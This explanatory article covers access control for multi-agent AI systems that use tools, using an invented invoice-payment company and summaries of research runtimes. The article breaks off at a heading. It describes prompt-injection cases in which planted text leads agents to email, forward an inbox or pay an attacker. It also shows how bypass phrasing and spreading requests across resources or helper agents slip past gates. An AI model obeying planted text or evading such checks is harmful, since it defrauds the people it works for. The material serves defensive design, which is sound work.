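# Roles, permissions and accountability in multi-agent AI systems that use tools

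## What is a governed multi-agent runtime?

A governed multi-agent runtime is software that runs several AI agents in different roles and controls which of their proposed actions take effect. One agent may draft an action and a second may check it, while only a third component holds the key needed to carry it out. This control is needed because, as *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) points out, a person can correct a chatbot's wrong answer before acting on it, but an agent that produces a wrong action has already acted.

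An *agent* is a language model that pursues a goal by choosing and calling tools over several steps. A *tool call* is the agent's request to run a function that reads data or has effects outside the model, such as reading a file or sending a payment. The *runtime* is the software around the models. It routes work between them, executes their tool calls, keeps the records and holds the credentials, meaning the passwords and keys that other systems accept as proof of permission.

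### From a sentence to a bank transfer

A hypothetical company uses AI to help pay its suppliers. At first it has a single agent. An employee in the accounts department types "Pay the invoice from the packaging supplier," and the request travels as follows.

1. The runtime puts the employee's sentence into a longer text, together with standing instructions and a description of each available tool, and sends the whole to the model.
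2. The model returns text. Part of it follows a fixed format that names a tool for reading files and the invoice to read. Nothing outside the model has changed yet.
3. The runtime recognises the format, opens the file and adds its contents to the text for the model's next turn.
4. The model now has the supplier's name, the amount (€4,800) and an account number to work with. It returns a second tool call, this time for the payment tool.
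5. The runtime connects to the bank with the company's credential and submits the payment, and the bank moves the money.

The model's part ended at step 4, when it output a piece of text. The runtime held the credential and made the connection. So the company can put a control between steps 4 and 5, in ordinary software, that will work the same way whether the model behaves well or badly.

Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a survey of agent design, draw the line in the same place. They write an agent as a pair, ⟨M, H⟩, where M is the model (or a set of models) and H is the "harness", their word for the runtime. The model supplies reasoning and proposes actions. It does not by itself settle which actions the system permits, where long-term records live or how anyone validates the result. Those jobs fall to the harness, which the survey breaks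 into six parts: an interface for observations, a manager for the model's context, a control loop, an interface for actions, a store for state, and a layer for verification and governance. (Their "agent" covers both halves of the pair. The narrower sense above is handier here, because it keeps the party that proposes apart from the software that executes.)

### Telling a model, and withholding the means

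The easiest control to add is a sentence in the standing instructions, such as "Never send a payment without approval." Jing tested how well models follow such instructions. Three language models from different families received the same instruction to require explicit approval before any dangerous action, and each then judged 150 cases five times. Of the 2,250 attempted calls, 2,164 returned a readable decision. The models permitted 78.1% of the plainly dangerous operations and 94.7% of the bypass attempts, which disguise a forbidden operation, for instance by spelling a file path in an unusual way.

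The models failed in different ways. One treated the words "please execute this" as authorisation and permitted every dangerous operation. The other two were so cautious that they required confirmation for legitimate deletions inside the agent's own workspace. When Jing repeated the same case at temperature 0, the setting that should make a model's output most stable, the runs agreed only 48.7% to 71.3% of the time. Jing concludes that "a prompt is a request, not an enforcement mechanism".

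This is one preprint by one independent researcher, who tested one wording of the instruction, and the models might well score better with a better prompt. The models also ruled on actions that Jing had written for them, so the figures do not measure how often a working agent would propose such actions unasked. Weak models do not explain the results, since Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was among the three tested and, by majority verdict over its five runs, allowed 53 of 59 bypass cases. The instability matters as much as the averages, because a company does not have a rule if it cannot predict whether the same request will get the same answer tomorrow.

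A runtime can also prevent an action by withholding the tool the agent would need. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) gives the example of a two-step plan to add up a cost and then email the result. During the first step, the runtime supplies only a calculator. An attacker may have planted a sentence in the data telling the model to send an email. This is *prompt injection*, text that a model reads as content and obeys as a command. Even if the model is completely fooled, it can't send the email during this step because it has no email tool to call.

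To withhold a tool from an agent, the runtime has to block calls to it at execution. Leaving the tool off the list shown to the model changes the model's information but does not stop the runtime from executing a call that names the tool. *Metis* (2026), a runtime design for agents that write software, separates visibility from authority. Its "skills", blocks of text that an agent can load, change the agent's instructions and the tools visible to it, but do not give it another way to gain authority.

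Withholding tools cannot prevent the misuse of a tool that an agent needs for its task. Del Rosario and colleagues describe a plan to fetch a company report from the web and email a summary to the chief executive. Whoever controls the website can put malicious text into the report, and the agent will then deliver that text by following its plan. Because the agent needs the email tool and is permitted to use it, a person or a program must check what each call sends.

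### Two reasons for giving agents roles

Developers first gave agents roles to improve their work, as in the 2023 frameworks AutoGen and MetaGPT. *Verify-Gated Completion as Admission Control in a Governed Multi-Agent Runtime* (Nguyen and Tran, 2026) describes AutoGen as built on coordination between specialised roles, and MetaGPT as extending that idea towards a whole software organisation. The paper finds no clear account in this work of who may declare a task done, and on what evidence.

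A role of the older kind can be just a paragraph of instructions. One copy of a model is told that it is a programmer, another is told that it is a reviewer, and both use the same tools with the same credentials. This may improve the code, but it does not divide authority, because the programmer can do anything the reviewer can, including release the code unreviewed. One can test which kind of role a system has by imagining that an agent ignores its role description altogether. If that agent could then do something the designers had reserved for another agent, the roles divide labour but not authority.

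In the plan-then-execute pattern that Del Rosario and colleagues recommend, a planner writes out all the steps before the system reads any outside data, and an executor then carries them out one at a time. In some versions, a verifier inspects the plan before execution begins. The pattern saves money because the large, expensive model runs only at the start, and it improves security because text that arrives later cannot add a step to the plan. However, a company could easily get the savings while still giving every agent access to every credential.

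Now let the invented company split its single agent into four, this time to divide authority:

- The **reader** opens each invoice and extracts the supplier, the amount and the account number.
- The **preparer** drafts a payment from those data.
- The **verifier** compares the draft with the invoice and with the company's supplier records, and accepts or rejects it.
- The **executor** releases the money, and it alone can use the bank credential.

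In general terms, the preparer is a *proposer*, the party that drafts an action or claims a result. The reader processes documents written by strangers, which makes it the most likely victim of prompt injection, and it cannot make payments. Del Rosario and colleagues note that plain code can do a job like the executor's, and plain code does not follow instructions written in invoices.

### Principles from older computer security

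The rules behind this arrangement are older than language models. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) set out vocabulary that security engineers still use. Its principle of *least privilege* holds that every program and user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. This mainly limits the damage from an accident or error. It also helps investigators, because fewer programs could have misused a given privilege. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes the rule as control AC-6 in SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls, and applies it to users and to "processes acting on behalf of users", a category that includes agents.

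*Separation of duties* means that no single party can both propose and approve a sensitive operation. The idea began in accounting, and David Clark and David Wilson brought it into computer security in 1987. They argued that businesses worry most about fraud and error by their own authorised staff, and that different people should therefore perform different steps of a transaction. NIST's control AC-5 requires organisations to document which duties need separating and to define access rights that support the separation. Role prompts leave out the access rights. NIST also says that the people who administer access should not administer the audit. It claims only that separation reduces the risk of malicious activity without collusion, since two parties who work together can defeat it. That limit is important when the parties are copies of one model.

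A *reference monitor* is a component that checks every attempt by a program to reach data, devices or other programs against a list of what that program may do. The idea comes from work on shared military computers in the early 1970s. A reference monitor must be tamper-proof, impossible to bypass, and small enough for people to analyse and test thoroughly. A large language model is poorly suited to this role because nobody can analyse one that thoroughly. A short program with a list of rules is much better suited. Jing's system, for comparison, has 1,635 lines of code and 17 rules.

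Even a perfect monitor can check too little. If it checks only whether the executor may make payments, every payment passes, and the preparer can exploit that by submitting a draft with the wrong account number. Security engineers call the executor in this position a *confused deputy*, meaning a party with high privileges that can be led to use them for someone who lacks them. The runtime must also check on whose behalf the executor is paying, and whether that party had the right to request the payment.

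### Admission control and its three uses

*Admission control* is a check, made at a fixed point, on whether a request may proceed. Writers on agents use the term for quite different decisions, so readers can easily mistake a claim about one for a claim about another.

The first use concerns load. *Runtime safety and admission control*, a documentation page for an agent toolkit in the programming language Erlang, describes a controller that caps the work in progress. In its sample settings, at most 256 pieces of work may run at once, with 16 for an ordinary agent, and a request over the cap either waits in a queue or is refused immediately. Such a controller protects the machine from overload but doesn't check whether an action is authorized, so it would admit a fraudulent payment whenever the load was below the cap.

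The second use is the *action gate*, a separate check in the same toolkit that decides, before a tool call runs, whether the agent may make it. The toolkit's policy *fails closed*, meaning it refuses when information is missing, unclear or late. If the operator forgets to write a list of permitted tools, the policy treats the list as empty. When the policy denies a call, the runtime does not pass it to a human for approval, so a tired employee cannot approve a forbidden action without thinking.

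A gate can do more than allow or deny an action. *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (2026) lists six results: allow the action, ask for more evidence, hold it for approval, deny it, defer it under uncertainty, or just record it where the runtime has partial control. For agents that act through physical machines, *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) adds a decision about what monitoring should stay active while the action runs. This is useful when an action takes time and can go wrong partway through.

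The third use is the *completion gate*, a check on an agent's claim that it has finished a task. Nguyen and Tran observe that a worker can claim success before the evidence is strong enough. In their runtime, agents may only propose completion, and a verifier that can read the work but not alter it decides whether to accept the claim. They compare this to the tests that software teams run before a change can move towards release. Their evidence comes from one operator's system and mostly from synthetic events, so it can show that such a gate leaves an inspectable record, but not that it improves task outcomes.

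The invoice company needs both of the later gates. Before the transfer, an action gate determines whether €4,800 may go to this account. After the executor reports that it has paid the invoice, a completion gate checks for the bank's confirmation before anyone closes the file. If this gate accepts a false report, the supplier goes unpaid, and if it rejects a true one, an agent may pay the invoice a second time.

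### Responsibility, traceability and accountability

Suppose all the checks pass and the €4,800 still goes to a thief. Perhaps the thief had altered the supplier records weeks earlier, so the verifier compared one false account number with another. The company will want to know what happened and, separately, who is accountable for it.

*Responsibility* for a task belongs to whoever has the job of doing it. The executor was responsible for releasing the money, and it did so correctly given the information it had. *Traceability* is the ability to reconstruct what happened. It depends on an *audit trail*, which records proposals, decisions, approvals and effects, and on the *delegation chain*, which is the sequence of grants from a person through one or more agents to the tool call. With good records, the company could show that the preparer drafted the payment, the verifier accepted it at 14:02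 and the executor released it a second later, all under a grant from the accounts department. Those records would still not settle who has to cover the loss.

*Accountability* is the duty of an identifiable person or organisation to explain an action and bear its consequences. Nguyen and Tran's runtime records a responsible owner for every task and, in a separate field, an accountable party. It also records who can veto an unsafe outcome. If a task has no owner, the completion gate rejects the claim that it is complete. This improves on a system in which nobody knows who must act next. But the accountable-party field accepts any name the operator enters, so an agent's name would pass the software's check and leave the company with nobody to hold to account.

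The difficulty goes back to Saltzer and Schroeder's definition of a *principal* as the entity that receives authorisations in a computer system and is "thus the unit of accountability". That inference was reasonable when an individual was behind each account. An agent with its own account can receive authorisations like any other principal, but it cannot repay the €4,800.

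## How should tools and permissions be divided among specialised agents?

The invoice company has five powers to share among its four agents: reading supplier mail, reading the ledger (its records of suppliers and past payments), writing a draft payment, approving a draft, and releasing money. One workable division is this:

| Agent | Supplier mail | Ledger | Write draft | Approve | Release payment | Damage it can still do |
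|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | Read | No | No | No | No | Report a false amount or account number, or miss an invoice |
| Preparer | No | Read | Yes | No | No | Draft a payment to the wrong account, draft one twice, or copy ledger data into the payment's reference line |
| Verifier | Only the invoice under review | Read | No | Yes | No | Accept a false draft, or block genuine ones |
| Executor | No | No | No | No | Approved drafts only | Pay late, pay twice or fail to pay |

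No agent can both write and approve a draft, and no agent that reads a stranger's text can release money, but every agent can still do some damage. One easily overlooked risk is the reference line that the preparer writes. The supplier sees this line on its bank statement, so the preparer can use it to send confidential figures out of the company, even without an email tool.

A thief needs both a false draft and an approval, and can try to get both with one malicious invoice. The invoice reaches the verifier as well as the reader, because the verifier has to compare it with the draft.

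### Separate credentials and the confused deputy

The table divides authority only if the four agents do not share a credential.

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance from six national cyber agencies, advises developers to give each agent its own identity, with its own keys or certificates, and to refuse any agent or key not in a trusted registry. The agencies are the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US National Security Agency, and the national cyber centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA (2026) announced the guidance on 1 May 2026.

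The agencies use an invented procurement case to explain the confused deputy problem. An organisation lets an agent handle procurement approvals and messages to vendors. For convenience, it gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and it reviews those permissions only once, at deployment. Other agents gradually come to trust the procurement agent's output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and sends the agent carefully worded requests. The agent changes contracts and approves payments, which an ordinary user could not do, and the actions trigger no alert because they come from a trusted identity.

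Least privilege would have denied this agent access to the contracts. But some component must be able to approve payments, and an attacker can target that component. The invoice company's payment tool could therefore require an approval that names the specific draft, amount and account, so that the executor's credential alone would not be enough to make a payment.

Checking permissions only at start-up is a separate fault, because circumstances can change afterwards. The invoice company might suspend a supplier at eleven o'clock while an agent that started at nine still has the old permission in memory. In another of the agencies' scenarios, a customer-support agent keeps relying on stored authorisation decisions after an attacker has compromised one of its components, so the attacker reaches account functions that should have required a fresh check for every request. ASD's ACSC and its partners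 recommend verifying identity and authorisation at every request, issuing credentials for high-impact actions only when they are needed, and revoking them when the job ends. They also want delegations to expire and agents to be prohibited from changing their own privileges.

The agencies illustrate this expert advice with scenarios but offer no measurements to support it. They also say organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which seems to rule out letting the invoice agents release money.

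### Permissions by role, by task and by step

A company can fix permissions for as long as an agent holds its role, for one task, or for a single step.

Under a role permission, the preparer may write drafts to any supplier, for any amount, all year. If someone hijacks the preparer, it can produce a hundred false drafts before anyone notices. A task permission for the packaging invoice would allow one draft, to that supplier, for at most €4,800. A step permission would also make the drafting tool available only after the reader has returned the invoice data, then remove it once the draft exists. Each narrower permission leaves a hijacked agent with less to misuse, but someone must work out exactly what the agent will need for every invoice.

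Role and step permissions can be combined. Del Rosario and colleagues use the role to limit the kinds of action an agent may ever take, and step permissions to narrow those limits further. In their plan-then-execute pattern, the planner can list the tool each step requires, so the runtime can get the step permissions from the plan with little extra work. The planner itself may need no tools.

Planning first makes the system rigid. If a supplier's invoice covers two orders, the original plan may no longer fit, and the system has to make a new one. If the planner reads the invoice before replanning, it loses the protection of planning first, because the invoice can then influence which tools the new plan includes.

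### Progent: tighten freely, loosen only with approval

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) lets permissions change during a task but treats tightening and loosening differently. A policy is a list of rules, each of which allows or forbids a tool and can set conditions on its arguments, such as the recipient of a message. Forbidding rules take precedence, and a call that matches no rule fails.

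A language model writes the first policy from the user's request, before any outside text arrives, and proposes changes as the agent learns more. Write A(P) for the set of all tool calls that policy P allows. A new policy P′ takes effect automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

meaning that P′ allows nothing that P did not. Any other change needs approval. An SMT solver, a program that settles logical formulas mechanically, makes the comparison over all possible arguments, so a language model's opinion plays no part in it. Shi and colleagues call the result "monotonic confinement": the set of permitted actions can only shrink unless someone approves an expansion.

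In the running example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The list calls for a summary of recent emails, posted to the user's account on the chat service Slack, so the model proposes three more tools. This is an expansion and needs approval. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the policy narrows automatically so that messages can go only to that name. One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to an outsider. If the model follows it and proposes adding the email tool, the solver identifies an expansion and the approver can refuse.

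Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two collections of simulated attacks, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer. AgentDojo covers banking, Slack, travel and office work, with malicious instructions planted in the results of tool calls. Progent cut the share of successful attacks on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. On ASB, which has ten agent scenarios, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining failures on ASB involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. Agents completed about as many legitimate tasks with Progent as without it. With a simpler defence that granted or withheld whole tools, ignoring their arguments, more attacks succeeded on AgentDojo and agents completed fewer legitimate tasks than with Progent.

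These headline results do not test monotonic confinement, because the researchers set the approver to accept every expansion, simulating the worst case of a careless user. The improvement must therefore come from the policies that the model wrote and their strict enforcement. Even without later updates, the first policy cut attack success on AgentDojo to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, attack success fell to zero. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so the reviewer would see few requests.

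The multi-agent test is closer to the invoice company, but it doesn't show whether separate permissions for each specialist would work better than a shared policy. The researchers built a coordinator and six specialists, including one for banking and one for web browsing, and applied a single policy to the whole group because all the agents worked for the same user. With this setup, Progent stopped more than 95% of the attacks that had otherwise succeeded. Without Progent, the group was slightly less vulnerable than a single agent and also slightly less useful. Shi and colleagues think isolation between the specialists is the likely reason for both.

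*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) also objects that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that malicious tool results might lead its update mechanism to loosen the limits. The solver addresses the second objection if the approver refuses bad expansions. It doesn't address the first, because it compares each policy with the previous one rather than with what the user wanted. If the first policy is too broad, every later policy can be too.

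### Delegation in L3M

Permissions can also widen when an agent hands part of its job to another agent. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a runtime from researchers at Amazon that prevents this by arranging agents in a tree. A person writes the grant of permissions at the root. An agent can create children and grant them permissions, but only within the limits of its own grant. If it asks for more for a child, the runtime refuses the whole request rather than trimming it to fit. The parent also lends the child part of its budget of model calls.

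No agent can grant itself permissions. Otherwise, a hijacked agent could give itself any permission it lacked. In the invoice company, a busy preparer could create ten helpers to write drafts, but neither those helpers nor any helpers they created could approve a draft.

L3M enforces grants through tokens, program values that each represent a permission. When an agent starts, the runtime creates a token for each permission in its grant. Every operation on files, the network or other outside systems requires the right token as an input, and only one part of the program can create each kind of token. An agent without network permission therefore lacks the token needed to fetch a web page, even if an injected instruction tells it to fetch one.

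Eisenach and colleagues wrote L3M in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs, and proved that the code that runs follows several of these rules. Even a direct child of the root agent has permissions outside the root's stored grant, because it also receives access to its parent's own work and mailbox, which the grant does not list. They therefore proved that every descendant's permissions lie within the root's stored grant plus those items for each ancestor. This theorem stops applying if a person later issues a new grant further down the tree. The theorems cover individual checks, and they argue, but do not prove, that the checks combine into a safe whole.

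The same paper divides the work of building software between two agents. The builder may write and compile a program but not run it, and the runner may run the program but not alter it. Their parent hands the compiled program to the runner by its digest, a short fingerprint computed from the exact bytes. The runner has no network access and can write only to one fresh folder. If someone injects an instruction into the builder, it can produce malicious code, but that code runs only if the parent hands it to the runner. However, compiling can itself execute code, so the build needs its own sandbox (an isolated environment). L3M applies the rule against self-granting to every agent, but users have to set up the builder and runner themselves.

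The invoice company could also use the fingerprint to tie the verifier's approval to the exact draft it saw. The preparer then couldn't change the account number after approval.

To measure how these limits affect performance, Eisenach and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 three attempts at each of 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a set of computer tasks with automatic tests. In one condition, L3M offered a shell, which lets the model run general commands on the computer. In another, it offered only tools whose effects the runtime could undo or whose reach was limited in advance by a token.

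| Configuration | Tasks solved within three attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Code, all permission checks off | 59.5% |
| L3M with a shell, no review | 41.7% |
| L3M without a shell | 27.0% |

The fairest comparison is between the two L3M arms, because the paper attributes the difference between L3M and Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding tool, to L3M's untuned software. The paper concludes that the restricted tools can do about two thirds of what the shell can. The loss looks larger when counted by individual attempts, with 34 successes using the shell and 18 using the restricted tools. In a further test, having a second model review every shell call did not significantly change the success rate, but the agents made about 85% more model calls. None of these runs included an attack, so they measure how the restrictions affect success and the number of model calls, but not how much protection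 they provide.

Other work since 2025 has taken a similar approach. Eisenach and colleagues name Agent libOS, another 2026 runtime, as the closest system to their own, L3M. It also gives child agents reduced authority, but its evidence comes from scripted runs rather than proofs like L3M's.

### SAGA: agents with different owners

A tree of grants suits agents that work for one person or company. But the packaging supplier may have its own agent, and the invoice company has no authority over it. For this situation, *SAGA* (Syros, Suri and colleagues, 2025) proposes a central service, the Provider, where people register themselves and their agents. Each owner writes a contact policy that lists which outside agents may start a conversation with theirs, and how many one-time keys each may have.

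Suppose the supplier's agent wants to ask about a late payment.

1. It asks the Provider for permission to contact the company's agent. The Provider checks the company's contact policy and hands over a one-time key.
2. The two agents use this key to derive a shared secret.
3. The company's agent issues an access token, which works only for the supplier's agent, expires at a set time and covers a fixed number of requests.
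4. When the token runs out, the supplier's agent has to return to the Provider, which checks the policy again.

The last step limits how stale a permission can become. A token that covers many requests saves time but gives a compromised agent longer to do harm.

Syros and colleagues built the system and tried eight kinds of attack on it, such as presenting an expired token, using another agent's token, and registering copies of an agent without a human owner. The system rejected seven. In the eighth, the attacker had a valid token and could communicate until the token reached its limits, as expected from the design. These tests confirm that the software follows its rules, but they don't measure how often real attackers would get valid tokens.

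SAGA added only 0.165 seconds to each of three tasks when the agents were in Asia and Europe, the Provider was on the US west coast and each token covered ten requests. Without SAGA, the fastest task, an expense report, took about 28 seconds, and the slowest, a blog post, took about six minutes.

All of this depends on the Provider, which Syros and colleagues assume follows the protocol, though it may be curious about its users. A Provider that broke the rules could give a key to an agent that the owner had barred. *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (2026) builds on SAGA and considers Byzantine participants, which may deviate from the rules in any way. It points out that the Provider both keeps the registry of agents and enforces access.

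### Text carries influence without carrying permission

A SAGA token limits who may send messages and how many they may send, but not the content. This also matters inside a company, because the reader agent must pass information to the preparer to be useful, and that information can change how the preparer uses its own permissions.

One response is to keep untrusted text away from any model that can act. CaMeL, a 2025 design by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, uses a privileged model to plan and a separate, quarantined model to read the untrusted text. According to Shi and colleagues, CaMeL derives the sequence of operations and the permitted data flows from the user's request, so outside text cannot alter the sequence. They see two drawbacks, the changes it requires inside the agent and its effect on usefulness.

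Eisenach and colleagues build a similar separation in L3M and calculate how much influence untrusted text still has. Their example is an agent that sorts bug reports, which anyone can write. The agent never reads the reports itself. Instead, a short program passes each report to a fresh subagent, which has no project files or network access and judges whether the report describes a fault in one part of the software. The program accepts only "yes", "no" or "unclear", and treats any other reply as "unclear". Even a malicious report that takes full control of the subagent can only choose among these three words, so it has at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of influence, provided that the timing and failures of the call reveal nothing else. The answer can still be wrong, and a wrong "no" could bury a serious fault.

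They apply the same reasoning to secrets that might leak out. A private agent can read confidential source code but has no network access, and it mails questions to a researcher agent that can search the web but cannot see the code. Let S be the source code, M the private agent's messages, E everything that the researcher sends out, and Z the information that was public anyway. If every route from S to E passes through M, and M always has a fixed length of k bytes, then

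I(S; E | Z) ≤ I(S; M | Z) ≤ H(M | Z) ≤ 8k bits.

Here, I measures how much one quantity reveals about another, and H measures how much information the messages contain. The researcher can't reveal more about the code than it received in the messages, however many pages it fetches. The conditions are hard to meet because even the number or timing of messages could carry a secret, and L3M does not yet enforce such a limit.

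The invoice company cannot limit its messages to three words, because the reader has to report an amount and an account number. A thief doesn't need to inject a command, since a false account number in the right field is enough. The company could reduce this risk by having the reader pick the supplier from a fixed list and the payment tool take the account number from the ledger. A malicious invoice could still inflate the amount or name the wrong supplier, but it could not introduce a new account.

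Free text is harder to control. Suppose the invoice includes the sentence "We have changed banks; Anna in accounts confirmed this by phone." The reader copies it into a notes field, and the preparer attaches it to the draft. The verifier then sees what looks like a remark from a colleague, and might approve a payment that doesn't match the ledger, using a permission it properly holds. Progent would not help if the payment stayed within the rules. Shi and colleagues exclude such attacks from Progent's scope, and give the example of a seller who tricks an agent into preferring one product among several valid options.

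A runtime could label the sentence with its origin and keep that label on every copy, so that the verifier can trace the sentence to the supplier. FIDES, another 2025 system, uses labels to control where data moves, although someone has to label the sources first. Eisenach and colleagues have designed labels that would follow information between agents, but L3M does not include them yet. Even with a label, the verifier would have to confirm the change of bank in a source the supplier cannot edit, for instance by having an employee ring the number already in the ledger.

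## How does a runtime decide whether a proposed tool call may run?

At the invoice company, the preparer may draft payments and the executor may release them. For each call, the action gate separately decides whether that payment should go to that account at that time, because the permissions alone don't settle this.

### From proposal to receipt

The packaging supplier's payment would pass through a full gate in seven steps.

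1. The preparer submits a typed proposal, a request with fixed fields for the tool, supplier, account, amount and invoice number. Each field accepts only the right kind of value, so an amount of "whatever we owe" fails at once.
2. The runtime identifies the agent and its role from its key or certificate, and ignores anything the text of the request claims about the sender.
3. A policy program compares the proposal with the company's rules and with the record of past actions.
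4. The program returns a verdict.
5. If the verdict calls for approval, the request waits until an authorised person or agent decides.
6. Just before contacting the bank, the executor checks that it holds exactly what the approver saw, that the approval is still valid and unused, and that nobody has suspended the supplier in the meantime.
7. The runtime writes a receipt with the proposal, the verdict, any approval and the bank's reply. A refused payment gets a receipt too.

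InfoQ's *Building a Least-Privilege AI Agent Gateway for Infrastructure Automation* describes much of this sequence for agents that change cloud servers. The agent sends the gateway a request to apply a plan (a file of changes). The gateway checks the form of the request, adds the agent's identity and submits it to Open Policy Agent (OPA), a widely used engine for access rules. If OPA denies the request, the request ends with an error. Otherwise, the gateway queues a job, and a short-lived program called a runner carries out the job in a fresh environment and then deletes that environment. The agent never holds the credentials for the servers.

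### The possible verdicts

The six results in *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* would apply to invoices roughly as follows.

| Verdict | Example | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | Known supplier, matching account, amount within the limits | The executor may pay |
| Seek more evidence | The draft has no purchase order | The preparer attaches one and the gate evaluates the draft again |
| Hold for approval | First payment to a new supplier | An employee decides |
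| Deny | The account differs from the one in the ledger | Nothing runs, and no approval can change that |
| Defer | The ledger is offline, so nobody can tell whether the invoice is already paid | Nothing runs until the uncertainty clears |
| Observe only | An outside platform reports a payment it has already made | The runtime records it |

Seeking evidence and deferring both postpone the payment, but only seeking evidence gives the agent something to do. "Observe only" means that the runtime had no chance to decide.

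Designers disagree about which outcomes a runtime should choose from. The paper's own benchmark uses four, including simulating the action first, but has no category for deferral. Some systems also have a "warn" verdict, which lets the action run, so it protects people only if someone reads the warning in time.

### Approving one exact payment, once

An employee sees "€4,800 to the packaging supplier, account ending 31" and clicks "approve". If the runtime stores only that she approved a payment to this supplier, a hijacked preparer can change the account number between her click and the transfer. The approval therefore has to include a fingerprint of every field she saw, like L3M's fingerprints of compiled programs, so that the executor can check the payment against it before sending the money.

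The fingerprint doesn't stop a payment from being made twice, because an identical second payment has the same fingerprint. The runtime must therefore also mark the approval as used when the executor starts to act on it. That leaves the case where the connection drops after the bank has received the payment but before it replies. If the executor resends the payment with the same reference number, a bank that checks references can recognise the duplicate.

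In InfoQ's example, the policy checks that the plan's fingerprint is on a list of registered plans, but, as the article acknowledges, nothing ensures that the runner executes the plan with that fingerprint. In the printed code, the runner applies whatever is in a particular folder, so anyone who can change the folder's contents after the decision can run a plan that the policy never evaluated.

The article suggests handling human approval by returning "Pending" and telling the agent to try again once an outside system such as Slack has issued a signed approval token. The token must be bound to the approved request, because the agent could change the request when it resubmits it.

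### Three payments of €4,800

Suppose the company allows at most €5,000 per payment and €10,000 per day, and the preparer proposes three payments of €4,800 on the same day. Let a be the proposed amount and S the total already released that day. The gate should allow the payment only if

a ≤ 5,000 and S + a ≤ 10,000.

| Payment | Gate without memory | Day's total if paid | Gate with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
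| First | Allow | €4,800 | Allow |
| Second | Allow | €9,600 | Allow |
| Third | Allow | €14,400 | Deny |

A gate without memory can check only the limit per payment, because the proposal doesn't include the running total S. The runtime has to take S from its own records, since a hijacked agent could report it as zero.

Even a gate with memory can fail if two requests arrive together. Suppose the gate reads S = 4,800 for both the second and third payments before it updates S for either. It computes a new total of €9,600 for each and approves both, so the three payments take €14,400 from the account. The gate must read the total, decide and update the total as one indivisible step. If the bank then rejects a payment, the runtime has to subtract its amount from the total.

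### The Agent Control Protocol

*Agent Control Protocol* (Fernandez, 2026) specifies a stateful gate and supplies working software for it. The sole author's company promotes the protocol. Version 1.30, from April 2026, requires a valid identity, a token for that kind of action, a valid delegation chain and an acceptable risk score before an action may run. An agent proves its identity by signing a fresh random challenge with its private key, so someone who steals only the token can't use it.

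The risk score is a sum, capped at 100:

R = min(100, B + F_res + F_ctx + F_hist + F_anom).

B depends on the kind of action, F_res on the sensitivity of the resource and F_ctx on circumstances such as the time of day. F_hist and F_anom depend on the agent's past actions. At the standard level of autonomy, the gate approves calls that score up to 39, sends those that score 40 to 69 to a person and denies those that score 70 or more.

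In the published example values, a payment scores 35 and a sensitive resource adds 15, so the packaging payment would score 50 and go to a person. Outside office hours it would score 65, and a recent denial would raise that to 85, so the runtime would refuse it. The calculation does not use a language model, so an auditor with the same request and records can reproduce the score. But the designer chooses the weights, and the paper does not link a score of 50 to a particular chance or size of loss.

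The score also ignores the amount of a transfer. In a five-turn demonstration, an instruction planted in a weather report twice led a small DeepSeek model to attempt a transfer of 9,999 to an attacker. The gate denied both attempts, then denied a legitimate transfer of 50 because the demonstration put every transfer in the same "restricted" class. The third denial locked the agent out of all its tools for five minutes.

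F_anom is the part that gives the gate its memory. It adds:

- 20 points if the agent has made more than ten requests for the same action on the same resource within a minute;
- 15 points if it has had at least three denials within 24 hours;
- 15 points if it has made at least three requests for the same action on the same resource within five minutes.

In his main test of memory, Fernandez sent 500 identical transfer requests, each with a base score of 35. With the history switched off, the gate approved all 500. With it on, the gate approved 2, sent 8 to a person, denied 3 and then blocked the remaining 487 through the lockout. All 500 requests carried the same timestamp, so none dropped out of the time windows. An attacker who spaced the requests out would get more of them approved. The invoice company's three payments, made an hour apart, would trigger none of these rules, which count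 requests and denials, not the amounts paid. The protocol's payment extension puts a maximum amount in the token, but enforcing the daily limit would still require a separate rule.

The same rules can block legitimate work. If the company paid twelve genuine invoices from one sensitive account within a minute, the twelfth request would score 35 + 15 + 20 + 15 = 85, and the gate would refuse it.

The gate's decisions also depend on how it groups requests. An earlier version counted all of an agent's requests together, and eleven harmless reads raised a sensitive transfer's score from 50 to 70, so the gate denied the transfer instead of referring it. The current version counts each combination of agent, action and resource separately. This prevents the false denial, but an agent can now keep each count low by spreading its requests over several resources. Separate agents also get separate counts.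 In a test with stricter thresholds, one agent got two approvals before the gate intervened, and five agents got ten in total. A preparer that can create ten helpers would therefore get ten extra allowances, so the invoice company should attach its daily limit to the bank account and not to the agent.

After approving a request, the gate issues a single-use execution token that expires quickly, and the system that carries out the action must consume it. The gate also logs its decision before the action runs. If it can't write the log entry, the token is invalid.

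As in L3M, an agent can pass on only permissions it holds, and here the original token also sets a maximum depth for delegation. Each delegated token contains a fingerprint of its parent, and revoking a token invalidates all its descendants. If the accounts department revoked the preparer's token, every helper would lose its authority too. Revocation can't reverse a payment, and it takes effect only when notice of it reaches the gate. Until then, a thief who steals an institution's signing key can issue valid-looking tokens.

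### What a checked model proves

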